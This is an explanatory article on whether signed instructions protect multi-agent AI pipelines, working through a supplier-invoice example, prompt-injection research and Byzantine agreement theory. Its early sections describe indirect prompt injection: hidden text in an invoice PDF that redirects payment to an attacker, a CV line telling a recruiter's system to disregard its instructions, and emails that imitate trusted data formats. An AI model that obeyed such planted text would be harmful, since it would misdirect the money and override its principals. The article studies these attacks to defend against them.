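# Signed Instructions and Provenance Guarantees in Multi-Agent AI Pipelines

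## Agent pipelines, injected instructions and what a signature proves

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a file reader or a payment service, and act on the results. In a pipeline, one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. For example, one agent might plan a job, another gather the documents, and another carry out the transaction. Most of the instructions in a pipeline come from other agents, and they may take effect before a person reads them.

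Cryptographers developed digital signatures decades ago so that the recipient of a message could check who wrote it and whether anyone had changed it on the way. Distributed-systems researchers used the Byzantine generals problem to work out how far signed messages help a group agree when some of its members lie. Some developers now want to sign the messages between AI agents too, for instance with authenticated prompts, in which each instruction carries a signature and a record of the instruction it came from. The safety this adds depends on what a signature proves and on how a language model treats the text it reads.

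### From text to tool calls

A language model only produces text, and an ordinary program around it turns some of that text into actions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop. The program keeps a text called the context. It begins with the system prompt, in which the developer describes the tools and how the agent should behave. The program adds the user's request and sends the whole context to the model. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and its arguments. If the output is a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the context and sends everything to the model again. After a few rounds, the context may contain two lines from the user and forty pages from emails and files.

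The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens (the fragments of words on which it computes). Special markers show where the user's turn ends and a tool's result begins, but *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) explains that the markers are part of the same sequence. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed with parameterised queries. These send the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine can never run the input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no such fix because they only predict the next token. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions, or label the data as data. David C regards both as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology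 that lacks it, and thinks the weakness may never go away completely.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that someone places in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types the text into the ordinary interface, for example to get a shop's chatbot to break its discount rules. In indirect injection, the attacker is someone else, who puts the text where the agent will later read it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the result as a mismatch of authority, in which the content steers the agent although its source has no right to direct it. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

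Choi and colleagues give a compact definition. Write I for the instructions in the context, D for the data and A for the attacker's text, which arrives as part of the data. The injection has worked when

LLM(I, D + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, D)

that is, when the model's output is nearly what it would have been had the attacker's text stood among the instructions.

An attacker can also mislead an agent without injecting instructions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. The attacker inserts a false "correction" into the transaction data, and the agent picks the right tool and colleague but transfers the wrong amount. Choi and colleagues study a version in which the attacker imitates the format of the data. The body of one email contains brackets and quotation marks arranged to look like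 a second email from a trusted sender. The model may mistake this text for a real email, even when the email tool has marked those characters as plain text. Across six models, attacks of this kind on data in the common JSON format succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time. The researchers count these attacks as indirect prompt injection too, because they arrive by the same route, though the agent continues to do the user's task.

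Both attacks depend on unsigned content: web pages, emails, documents and other text that carries no signature from a party the pipeline trusts.

### Four agents and an altered invoice

Suppose a clerk asks a company's pipeline to pay the week's supplier invoices. A planner agent breaks up the job and tells a reader agent to open each invoice and report the supplier, the amount and the bank account. A checker agent compares the report with the company's purchase orders and its register of suppliers. A payer agent then sends the payment order to the bank. The planner's message to the reader is what *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) calls a derived prompt, meaning an instruction that an agent writes while carrying out an earlier one. The clerk did not write the planner's message and will probably never see it.

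One of the invoices is a PDF from a paper merchant, for €4,200. An attacker intercepted the file on its way to the company and added hidden text stating that the merchant has changed banks, giving the attacker's account number, and stating that the finance office has already approved the change. The invoice looks the same on screen as it did before.

Hiding text in a PDF takes little skill. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) built 9,774 PDFs with hidden text from ordinary-looking documents such as invoices, by adding text in white, in a tiny font, beyond the edge of the page or in a mode that PDF viewers do not draw. People viewing the page don't notice the added text, but programs that extract the text pick it up. Extraction also discards positions, colours and drawing modes, so an agent that receives only the extracted text no longer has the evidence that part of it was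 hidden.

Attackers may not need to hide their instructions if no person checks the page. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that a short, plain invoice with the attacker's request added at the bottom succeeded on one test task against all four models that people had attacked by hand. It also worked on Claude Opus 4.7, where more elaborate messages posing as an authority often failed. This kind of fraud is a standard concern, and one of the cases in *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, is an invoice with a hidden instruction to change the bank account.

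*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against injection, includes a bill with injected text that is written as if it came from the user and ends with her typed name. A model can't verify from the tokens alone that she wrote it. A program can check such a claim if the message carries a cryptographic signature, which explains much of the interest in signing.

### What a successful check proves

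A digital signature scheme uses a pair of matching keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a message, the owner's program first runs it through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find two texts that produce the same string. The program then computes the signature from that string and the private key. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can check the signature. According to *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, a successful check establishes that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. The recipient can also show the signature to an outsider as evidence, so the signer cannot easily deny signing the message later.

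A signature strongly guarantees a message's origin and integrity, provided that the key stays secret and the recipient has matched the public key to the right party. It does not guarantee that the content is true. If the checker agent signs "this account belongs to the paper merchant", the signature proves that the checker's key signed the sentence, but the account may still belong to the attacker. A signature also does not by itself stop someone from recording a valid payment order and sending it again, so such orders need a serial number or a time that the bank can check. NIST warns in the standard that using a conforming product does not make the surrounding system secure.

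A hash-based message authentication code, or HMAC, does a similar job with one secret key that sender and receiver share. For a message M and a key K, brought to a fixed length, the sender computes a tag

T = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

where H is a hash function, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, ‖ joins them end to end, and opad and ipad are fixed patterns. The receiver repeats the computation and compares. A match proves that somebody who knows K made the tag for exactly this message. It cannot prove which of them did, and so, as Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, point out, the assurance does not carry over to third parties as a signature's does. If all four invoice agents shared one key, the payer could not tell an approval by the checker from one that the reader had made up.

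Neither device establishes the order of events. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a time-stamping service that does so by including in each new certificate a hash that depends on the certificates before it. To insert a back-dated record, a forger would have to change certificates that other customers already hold, or find two inputs with the same hash. The one remaining attack the paper identifies is for a dishonest service to prepare an entire false chain, long enough that whoever checks it gives up before reaching the end. A hash chain therefore protects a record only if someone outside the record-keeper's control holds a copy of some link.

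Rajagopalan and Rao apply the idea to an agent's accumulated history. After every step the new hash covers the old hash, the signature on the request and the result that came back:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ signature ‖ result)

Anyone who later inserts, deletes or edits an entry breaks the hash chain. But the altered invoice is the actual result of a properly signed request to open a file, so it is hashed like any other result and the chain still passes verification.

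An attestation is a signed statement that a component, a computation or a step is what someone says it is. In remote attestation, a device reports on itself. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among an attester, which produces signed evidence, a verifier, which compares the evidence with reference values, and a relying party, which decides how to act on the result. The evidence often comes in layers. For example, start-up code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system. In *Software attestations*, part of SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, an attestation is a signed statement about a piece of software. In Rajagopalan and Rao's scheme, an attestation certifies a step in a workflow, so an agent can be barred from customer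 records until an attestation confirms that another step has anonymized them.

In the invoice pipeline, a remote attestation could prove that the reader runs the approved model and code, but not that it will handle the paper merchant's PDF correctly. A manipulated agent, which runs the right software with the right key but follows an attacker's text, passes this check. A step attestation has a similar limit, because a checker that has accepted the false approval can sign "account verified" without looking up the account.

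*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) states that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission", where provenance means the record of where a text came from and what happened to it. The paper tested a pipeline much like this one, with a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor, and required an HMAC-signed token for each action. An attacker who controlled the validator was then given the signing secret. With the token check alone, the unsafe actions went through just as they did with no protection. A separate rule file, which the executor consulted for every action, stopped them. The token's failure follows almost by definition, since anyone who holds an HMAC key can make valid tags, and this comparison rests on a single run of 60 tasks.

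### Who could sign what

Messages in the invoice pipeline pass between parties at nine points, and at each point some party could hold a signing key. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes signing at every one of these points. The caller signs its request and the service signs its result. A policy enforcement point, which is ordinary program code, checks the signature and the company's rules before anything runs.

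| Message | Who could sign it | What a valid signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the planner | The clerk | Whether the clerk may order payments |
| PDF to the company's inbox | The paper merchant | Whether the merchant is honest and its key safe |
| Derived prompt to the reader | The planner | Whether it matches what the clerk wanted |
| Extracted text to the reader | The file tool | Whether the text is true, or visible on the page |
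| Report to the checker | The reader | Whether hidden text shaped the report |
| Supplier's entry to the checker | The supplier register | Whether the entry is correct and current |
| Approval to the payer | The checker | Whether the checker judged soundly |
| Payment order to the bank | The payer | Whether the account is the merchant's |
| Receipt to the company | The bank | Whether the company owed the money |

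The table omits the crossing from the program to the model because nobody can sign there. After the program checks a signature, it passes the text to the model, which receives it as tokens alongside the rest of its input.

Whether the signatures help depends on what the attacker can do. The payer's check rejects an approval that someone on the network has altered, but it accepts a false one signed with the checker's stolen key. The attacker in the example did neither, and instead changed an invoice that the merchant had not signed, so there was no signature to forge. If the merchant had signed it, the company could have noticed the change, provided that it refused unsigned invoices. The file tool can sign the text exactly as it found it in the file, the reader can sign a report with the wrong account number, and if the checker accepts the false approval, every later signature is valid too.

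*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of attacks on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, finds the same gap in a purchasing system. The protocol's signed mandates protect the execution of a payment, but not the reasoning that leads an agent to issue a mandate. For each message in the table, one therefore has to ask which attackers a signature would stop, and what the pipeline can do about an attacker who only writes text for an agent to read.

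## Reaching agreement among traitors, with and without signatures

In the Byzantine generals problem, a set of computers must all act on the same information, although some may be broken or hostile. A computer with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including equivocate, which means sending conflicting statements to different participants. In the invoice pipeline, a manipulated planner would equivocate if it gave the checker one account number and the payer another.

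The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) had already proved the main results in the plainer language of processors and faults. In a later note on the 1982 paper, Lamport explains that he retold them as a story because he thought the problem deserved attention, and he had seen how much attention another problem got because Edsger Dijkstra had posed it as a puzzle about dining philosophers.

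### The two conditions and the four assumptions

Several divisions of the Byzantine army camp around an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a common plan, such as to attack or to retreat, but some of them are traitors. If every general sends his opinion to all the others and follows the majority, a traitor can send "attack" to some generals and "retreat" to others. When the loyal generals are almost evenly split, they will count different majorities, and part of the army will attack alone.

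Voting therefore works only if all the loyal generals hold the same list of opinions. Lamport and colleagues reduce this to the problem of passing on one general's opinion at a time. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and a solution has to meet two conditions:

- **IC1:** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2:** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that he sent.

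IC stands for interactive consistency. When the commander is loyal, IC1 follows from IC2, so IC1 matters only when he is a traitor. To solve the original problem, the generals repeat the procedure, each taking one turn as commander and sending the order "use this value as my opinion".

Neither condition requires the order to be good. A traitorous commander who sends the same disastrous order to everyone satisfies IC1, and IC2 does not apply to him. The intended application was machines in which several processors do the same calculation and vote on the result. The vote is useful only if the working processors start from the same input. Agreement ensures that they do, even when a faulty sensor has supplied a meaningless value.

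What the generals can achieve depends on what they can assume about their messages:

- **A1:** Every message that a general sends arrives unchanged.
- **A2:** The recipient of a message knows who sent it.
- **A3:** A general can detect that an expected message is missing.
- **A4:** Nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, or change a message he has signed without detection, and anyone can check that his signature is genuine.

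A1 and A2 prevent a traitor from interfering when two other generals talk. A3 deals with a traitor who sends nothing, since the lieutenants can then fall back on a default order, which in the paper is to retreat. Real computers meet A3 with a time-out, which requires an upper limit on delivery times and roughly synchronized clocks.

With only A1 to A3, the messages are what Lamport and colleagues call oral. The sender controls the entire content, so a lieutenant can misreport what the commander told him. Ordinary messages between computers are oral in this sense. A4 adds signatures, but it protects only loyal generals, because traitors may share their keys with each other. A single HMAC key shared by all the agents would not meet A4.

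### Three generals and one traitor

Suppose a commander and two lieutenants can send only oral messages. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander said "retreat". IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.

Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor. He sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who is loyal and passes on what he heard. Lieutenant 1 again has an order to attack from the commander and a report of "retreat" from Lieutenant 2. He cannot tell which of them is lying, so he must attack, as he would if the commander were loyal.

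Lieutenant 2 faces the same problem with an order to retreat and a report of "attack". For all he knows, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 is lying, so he retreats. Two loyal lieutenants have now done opposite things, which violates IC1.

More rounds of messages would not help the lieutenants agree. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal reasoning about such algorithms often goes wrong, and they refer readers to the 1980 paper for a rigorous proof. In that paper, Pease and colleagues allow any number of rounds and divide the processors into three groups, A, B and C. If B's members are the liars and C's true value is v, then A's members must record v as C's value. If A's members are the liars and C's true value is v′, then B's members must record v′. The proof constructs a set of lies for C that gives A's members exactly the messages they would see in the first case, and B's members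 exactly the messages they would see in the second. A's members then record v and B's members record v′, so they disagree however long the exchange goes on.

Roughgarden (2021), in *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3*, presents a later proof by Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, which makes it easier to see where signatures come in. Suppose someone offers a protocol by which Alice can send a bit to Bob and Carol even if one of the three is dishonest. Set up two machines for each role and connect the six in a ring:

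Alice – Bob – Carol′ – Alice′ – Bob′ – Carol – (back to Alice)

Alice has input 0 and Alice′ has input 1. Every machine has one neighbour in each of the other two roles, so each runs the protocol as if it were in an ordinary group of three. Alice and Bob would receive the same messages if a single dishonest Carol were simulating the other four machines, so Bob must output Alice's 0. Alice′ and Carol′ could likewise be facing a dishonest Bob, so Carol′ must output 1. But Bob and Carol′ are also neighbours and could be facing a dishonest Alice, so they must output the same value. No protocol can satisfy all three requirements.

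The proof works only if one dishonest party can convincingly simulate the other machines. It fails once the parties sign their messages, because a dishonest Carol would have to forge Alice's and Bob's signatures on messages they never sent, which she can't do.

### From one traitor to m

The result for three generals gives a bound for groups of any size. Suppose an oral-message algorithm let 3m generals cope with m traitors. Three generals could then use it by each simulating m of the 3m generals. One traitor among the three would produce at most m simulated traitors, which the algorithm can handle by assumption. The simulated loyal generals would satisfy IC1 and IC2, and so would the real loyal generals. Since three generals cannot cope with one traitor, no such algorithm exists.

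Without signatures, reaching agreement despite m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals, or four for one traitor, seven for two, and ten for three. A group of nine with three traitors can fail to agree, although its loyal members outnumber the traitors two to one.

Requiring only approximate agreement does not help. Lamport and colleagues consider generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time he ordered. If three generals could do this with one traitor among them, they could also agree exactly, which is impossible. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settled on a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would ask his colleague and copy his decision, or retreat if the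 colleague was also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants' times would never be more than ten minutes apart, so they could not choose opposite orders.

### Four generals without signatures

Adding a fourth general lets the loyal generals reach agreement despite one traitor. In the oral-message algorithm OM(1), the commander sends his order to the three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two what he received. Each lieutenant then takes the majority of the value he received from the commander and the two his colleagues reported.

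Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor. Lieutenant 2 receives "attack" from both the commander and Lieutenant 1, and perhaps "retreat" from Lieutenant 3. The majority is "attack", as IC2 requires, and Lieutenant 1 reaches the same result.

If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal. Suppose he sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 3. The lieutenants exchange honest reports, so each has two votes for attack and one for retreat, and they attack together. Whatever the commander sends, they will hold the same three values and reach the same decision.

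To handle more traitors, the algorithm is recursive. In OM(m), each lieutenant relays the commander's order by acting as the commander in a run of OM(m − 1) among the remaining generals. In OM(0), the commander sends his order and each lieutenant believes what he receives. The proof is by induction. If the original commander is loyal, enough lieutenants relay his order faithfully to outvote the traitors. If he is a traitor, at most m − 1 of the lieutenants are traitors, and there are more than 3(m − 1) lieutenants. OM(m − 1) therefore works among them and gives every loyal lieutenant the same list of reports.

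OM(m) can require many messages. Its last round can take (n − 1)(n − 2) … (n − m − 1) messages among n generals. That is up to 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages for seven generals with two traitors, and up to 3,024 for ten generals with three traitors.

### Three generals with signatures

The signed-message algorithm SM(1) handles one traitor with only three generals. The commander signs his order and sends it to both lieutenants, and each lieutenant forwards the signed order to the other. Each lieutenant keeps a set of the distinct orders he receives with the commander's valid signature. If the set contains one order, he obeys it. If it is empty, he retreats. If it contains several, he applies a rule that both lieutenants have fixed in advance, such as retreating.

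In the earlier example, the traitorous Lieutenant 2 wants Lieutenant 1 to believe that their loyal commander said "retreat". With signatures, he needs a retreat order signed by the commander, who never signed one. Lieutenant 1's set therefore contains only "attack", so he attacks, and IC2 holds.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor and signs "attack" for Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" for Lieutenant 2. The lieutenants forward the orders to each other, so both hold the set {attack, retreat}. They apply the same rule to it and both retreat, which satisfies IC1. They also know the commander is a traitor, because his signature is on two different orders and, by A4, only he could have signed them. Either lieutenant could show both orders to an outsider as proof.

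Signatures thus remove the ambiguity that kept the three generals from agreeing. Lieutenant 1 sees a signed order to retreat if the commander is lying, but not if the other lieutenant is. The algorithm exposes the commander because he signed contradictory orders. If he had signed the same bad order twice, the lieutenants would have carried it out without noticing a problem. In the invoice pipeline, comparing signed messages would reveal a planner that named two different accounts, but not one that gave everybody the attacker's account.

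### Why more traitors do not break it

To handle m traitors, the algorithm SM(m) has lieutenants add their own signatures as they pass an order on. Lamport and colleagues write v:0 for order v signed by the commander, and v:0:2:1 once Lieutenant 2 and then Lieutenant 1 have countersigned it. When a lieutenant receives a properly signed order that is new to him, he adds it to his set. If fewer than m lieutenants have signed it, he signs it too and sends it to every lieutenant who has not signed it. When no more messages can arrive, he applies the common rule to his set.

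IC2 is easy to prove. A loyal commander signs one order and sends it to everybody, and since nobody can forge a second one, every loyal lieutenant ends up with only that order.

To prove IC1, it is enough to show that any order in one loyal lieutenant's set is also in every other loyal lieutenant's set. Suppose that Lieutenants 1 and 2 are loyal and Lieutenant 1 accepts an order. If Lieutenant 2 has signed the order, he already has it. If he has not, and fewer than m lieutenants have signed, Lieutenant 1 countersigns it and sends it to him. If m lieutenants have signed but Lieutenant 2 has not, at least one of the signers must be loyal, because IC1 is only in doubt when the commander is a traitor, and then at most m − 1 of the lieutenants are traitors. That loyal signer sent the order to everyone else when he first received it, so Lieutenant 2 has it.

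This proof does not require a majority of the generals to be loyal. The algorithm works for any number of generals and traitors, though with fewer than m + 2 generals, at most one is loyal and agreement is trivial.

### Signature chains and the last-minute order

The proof assumes that a loyal lieutenant always has time to forward an order. A traitor can try to prevent this by sending the order late. The blog Decentralized Thoughts describes this tactic in a two-round protocol where the commander is the only traitor. The commander sends nothing in round 1. In the second and final round, he sends a signed order to attack to Lieutenant 1 alone. Lieutenant 1 has a valid order but no time to forward it, so he attacks while Lieutenant 2, who has received nothing, retreats.

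*Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) prevents this by requiring an order that arrives in round k to carry the signatures of k different participants. In the example, Lieutenant 1 ignores the order that arrives in round 2 because it has only the commander's signature, which would have been enough in round 1. The commander is the only traitor, so a second signer would have to be a loyal lieutenant, who would have sent the order to everybody.

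Decentralized Thoughts points out that Lamport and colleagues do not mention this rule when they present the signed algorithm. They come close to it later, in their remarks on time-outs, where how long a processor waits for a message depends on the number of signatures.

As an example of the rule with two traitors, suppose there are four generals, and the commander and Lieutenant 3 are disloyal. Without signatures, tolerating two traitors would require at least seven generals. The commander sends Lieutenants 1 and 2 a signed order to attack, and secretly sends Lieutenant 3 a signed order to retreat. If Lieutenant 3 countersigns the retreat order and shows it to Lieutenant 1 in round 2, Lieutenant 1 accepts it, adds his own signature and sends it to Lieutenant 2 in round 3. If Lieutenant 3 waits until round 3, the order needs three signatures, but he has only his own and the commander's. He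 could get a third only from a loyal lieutenant, who would also send the order to the other loyal lieutenant, so the traitors can reveal the retreat order to both loyal lieutenants or to neither.

Dolev and Strong also reduced the number of messages. In their protocol, a participant relays only the first two orders it accepts, because two different orders from the same commander prove him faulty, and everyone then uses the default order. Each participant sends at most two messages to each of the others, so the total grows with n². Ten generals with three traitors need at most 2 × 10 × 9 = 180 messages, compared with 3,024 in the last round of OM(3). With one extra round, m + 1 chosen participants can relay for everybody, which reduces the total to the order of nm. The messages are longer, however, since each may carry up to m + 1 signatures.

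A signature chain prevents faulty participants from inventing orders and proves that an order has already passed through other participants. Dolev and Strong's unsigned protocol replaces the chain with counts of how many participants vouch for a report. It needs 4m + 4 rounds, on the order of n⁵ messages, and more than 3m participants.

Roughgarden's *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #2* lists the signed protocol's assumptions. The set of participants is fixed, everyone knows everyone else's public key at the start, messages arrive within one tick of a shared clock, and the number of dishonest participants has a known limit. Lamport and colleagues add sequence numbers to stop anyone from reusing old orders.

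### Why it takes m + 1 rounds

Signatures reduce the number of participants needed for agreement, but they don't save time, at least in the worst case. Dolev and Strong proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in m rounds or fewer when n > m + 1, even if participants sign everything and the faulty ones do nothing worse than fail to pass messages on.

Decentralized Thoughts (2019) gives a short proof, after Aguilera and Toueg, for participants that can fail only by crashing. A situation is open if the pattern of crashes can still change the decision. At least one starting position is open. If the situation is open after some round and the next round is bound to settle it, there must be two versions of that next round that lead to opposite decisions and differ in a single crash. Typically, one participant crashes just before sending a message in one version and just after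 sending it in the other. Only the recipient can tell whether the message was sent. If the recipient then crashes before telling anybody, the survivors see the same thing in both versions and must make the same decision, which contradicts the assumption that the two versions lead to opposite decisions.

An adversary who crashes one participant per round can therefore prevent a decision until the end of round m − 1, and a similar argument shows that round m is not always enough to reach one. Participants that toss coins, however, can finish in a constant expected number of rounds. A run of m + 1 rounds is still possible but becomes exponentially unlikely.

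### When some generals cannot reach each other

So far every general could send a messenger to every other, but an agent in a pipeline often receives input only from the agent before it.

Reaching agreement with oral messages requires many routes between participants. Lamport and colleagues gave an algorithm for incomplete networks, but with the minimum of 3m + 1 generals, it still requires a direct line between every two of them. According to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), the exact requirement is that splitting the network must take the removal of at least 2m + 1 participants. Any two participants then have 2m + 1 separate paths between them. The sender sends a copy of the message along each path, and the recipient takes the majority. The traitors can spoil at most m copies, so at least m + 1 good ones arrive.

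With signatures, a single good copy of an order is enough, because the recipient can recognise it. Lamport and colleagues prove that the signed algorithm works for any number of traitors if the loyal generals are connected, meaning that a message can get from any of them to any other through loyal generals only. If there are at most m traitors and messages between loyal generals need at most d steps along such routes, SM(m + d − 1) solves the problem. They also show that no weaker condition is enough in general, because if every route from the commander to a lieutenant passes through a traitor, nothing can guarantee that the order arrives.

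Signatures also make broken lines easier to tolerate, for the same reason. In the oral algorithms, a line that garbles messages counts as one of the m permitted faults, just as a traitor does. With signatures, such a line has the same effect as a missing one.

If the generals are in single file, the commander can reach only Lieutenant 1, who can reach only Lieutenant 2, who can reach only Lieutenant 3. The commander signs an order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor. He cannot change "attack" to "retreat", because the commander's signature would no longer match. As Pease and colleagues put it for processors, a faulty relay may refuse to pass a value on, but it cannot alter the value without being detected. Lieutenant 2 can still keep the order to himself, which harms only the generals behind him. Lieutenant 3 then hears nothing and retreats by default while Lieutenant 1 attacks, so both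 IC1 and IC2 fail.

How much this matters depends on what an agent does when it receives no signed order. Suppose the planner in the invoice pipeline signs an order to pay the paper merchant at the account in the supplier register, and the order reaches the payer through the reader and the checker. If the payer does nothing without a signed order, a manipulated reader can stop the payment but cannot redirect it. With a direct line from the planner to the payer, the reader could not stop the payment either.

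The guarantee covers an order that each relay copies word for word, but agents in a pipeline usually write new text. The reader, for example, opens the PDF and writes a report or a derived prompt in its own words. In the theorem's terms, the reader is then the commander of a new order, which the planner's signature does not cover.

### Agreement in general

A commander sending an order is one of several agreement problems. In another, which researchers call strong consensus, every participant starts with its own proposal, and if all the loyal participants propose the same thing, that must be the decision. An example would be a panel of checkers that each examine an invoice and then settle on "pay" or "refuse".

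Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive*, prove a theorem that covers the whole family. They describe each problem by a rule, val, which states what decisions are admissible given the proposals of the loyal participants. The difficulty is that nobody knows who the loyal participants are. Let c be a list of participants with their proposals. Up to m of the n participants may be traitors who have behaved normally so far, so the real list of loyal participants could be c or any shorter list c′ that leaves out possible traitors. A safe decision has to be admissible for all of these. The containment condition requires a computable function Γ that finds such a decision for every c:

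Γ(c) ∈ ⋂ val(c′), taken over every list c′ that c contains

The theorem applies to all non-trivial problems, meaning those where no single decision is admissible in every case. With signatures, such a problem is solvable exactly when it meets the containment condition. Without signatures, n must also be greater than 3m.

A commander's order meets the condition for any number of traitors, since the lieutenants can always choose what the commander proposed. Strong consensus can meet it only if n > 2m, even when every message is signed. Suppose that two of four checkers may be traitors, and that two propose "pay" and two propose "refuse". If the first pair are loyal, the decision must be "pay", and if the second pair are, it must be "refuse". Signatures establish only what each checker said, so the loyal checkers can't tell which case they are in, and no decision is safe in both.

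Strong consensus also guarantees little when the loyal participants disagree, because they may then adopt a traitor's proposal. Civit and colleagues explain that honest members of a blockchain rarely propose identical blocks, so blockchains instead require the decision to pass a check that anyone can perform, such as whether a client has correctly signed the transaction.

Civit and colleagues show that for every non-trivial problem in the family, the number of messages must grow at least with m² in the worst case. Dolev and Reischuk (1982) had already proved this for a commander's order in *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement*, along with a minimum of n(m + 1)/4 signatures. To prove the signature minimum, they compare two runs in which everyone is loyal, one where the commander sends 0 and one where he sends 1. If some general exchanged signatures with only m others across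 both runs, those m could turn traitor and show him the run with 0 while everybody else saw the run with 1.

*Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication* (Lewis-Pye, 2026) asks which part of reaching agreement requires quadratic communication. When somewhat fewer than a third of the participants are faulty, signed messages can determine the outcome with communication on the order of only m log m. The quadratic communication is needed to make sure that every loyal participant learns the outcome.

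Protocols for strong consensus are still improving. The most efficient ones for n > 2m relied on threshold signatures, which compress many signatures into one but need a trusted party, or a complicated protocol, to hand out matching keys. With ordinary signatures, the amount of communication grew with n³ until *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (Dufay and Wattenhofer, 2026) reduced it to roughly n^2.3.

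The table gives the bounds for n participants, of whom up to m may be traitors, on a network that delivers every message on time.

| | Without signatures | With signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-trivial agreement problem | Solvable if the containment condition holds and n ≥ 3m + 1 | Solvable if the containment condition holds |
| One commander's order (IC1 and IC2) | n ≥ 3m + 1 | Any n |
| Strong consensus | n ≥ 3m + 1 | n ≥ 2m + 1 |
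| Rounds for a commander's order, worst case, no coin tosses | m + 1 | m + 1 |
| Messages for a commander's order, lower bound | Order of nm | Order of n + m² |
| Network needed for a commander's order | 2m + 1 separate paths between any two participants | A loyal path between any two loyal participants |

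## How stolen keys, reused sessions and slow networks weaken signed agreement

With the signed algorithm SM(m), loyal generals can agree on a commander's order no matter how many of the others are traitors. This guarantee assumes that they run a single agreement, that no loyal general has lost his key, that messages arrive within a known time, and that everybody knows in advance who is taking part and with which key. Agents in a company's pipeline may meet none of these conditions. If even one condition fails, tolerating m traitors can again require at least 3m + 1 participants, as it does with unsigned messages.

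### Two runs on the same keys

Suppose a loyal commander runs the protocol twice at the same time with his two lieutenants, signing "attack" in the first run and "retreat" in the second. Lieutenant 2, a traitor, shows Lieutenant 1 the signed "retreat" from the second run during the first. Lieutenant 1 now holds two different orders with the commander's genuine signature. He concludes that the commander is a traitor and retreats, which violates IC2.

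Lindell, Lysyanskaya and Rabin (2004), in *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement*, prove that no signed protocol can survive even two parallel runs unless more than two thirds of the participants are loyal. Lindell (2003), in *The Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement*, adds that this holds for randomized protocols too. The theorem assumes that loyal participants treat each run as if it were the only one, while the traitors coordinate across runs. Lindell (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Multi-Party Protocols*, defends this asymmetry because people design protocols independently and can hardly make them all coordinate, but it would be careless to assume that an attacker can't coordinate across them.

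The ring of six machines from the unsigned case shows why signatures stop helping when two runs share keys. In the ring, Alice′, Bob′ and Carol′ are second copies of Alice, Bob and Carol. In a single run, a dishonest Carol would have to forge signatures to simulate the other machines. With two runs, the real Alice and Bob act as Alice and Bob in the first and as Alice′ and Bob′ in the second, signing with the same keys in both. Carol plays only Carol and Carol′, using her own key, and passes messages between the runs, so every signature in the ring is genuine. A dishonest Bob or Alice can do the same, so the contradiction from the unsigned case returns.

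A pipeline that pays forty invoices in parallel, with one key per agent, is open to the same attack, because a signed "approved" for one invoice could be reused for another.

Running the agreements one after another helps only partly. Lindell and colleagues show that a deterministic protocol with r rounds that tolerates a third or more traitors can stay secure for at most 2r − 1 runs, which is three for a two-round protocol such as SM(1). A deterministic participant signs the same reply whenever it is in the same situation, so a traitor can collect replies in early runs and use them later. Randomized protocols can avoid this repetition, and they give two that stay secure for any polynomial number of successive runs. One needs a loyal majority. The other tolerates any number of traitors, but according to the journal version, *On the composition of authenticated Byzantine Agreement* (2006),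 its complexity for n participants is on the order of 2ⁿ · n!, which is about 3.7 billion for ten.

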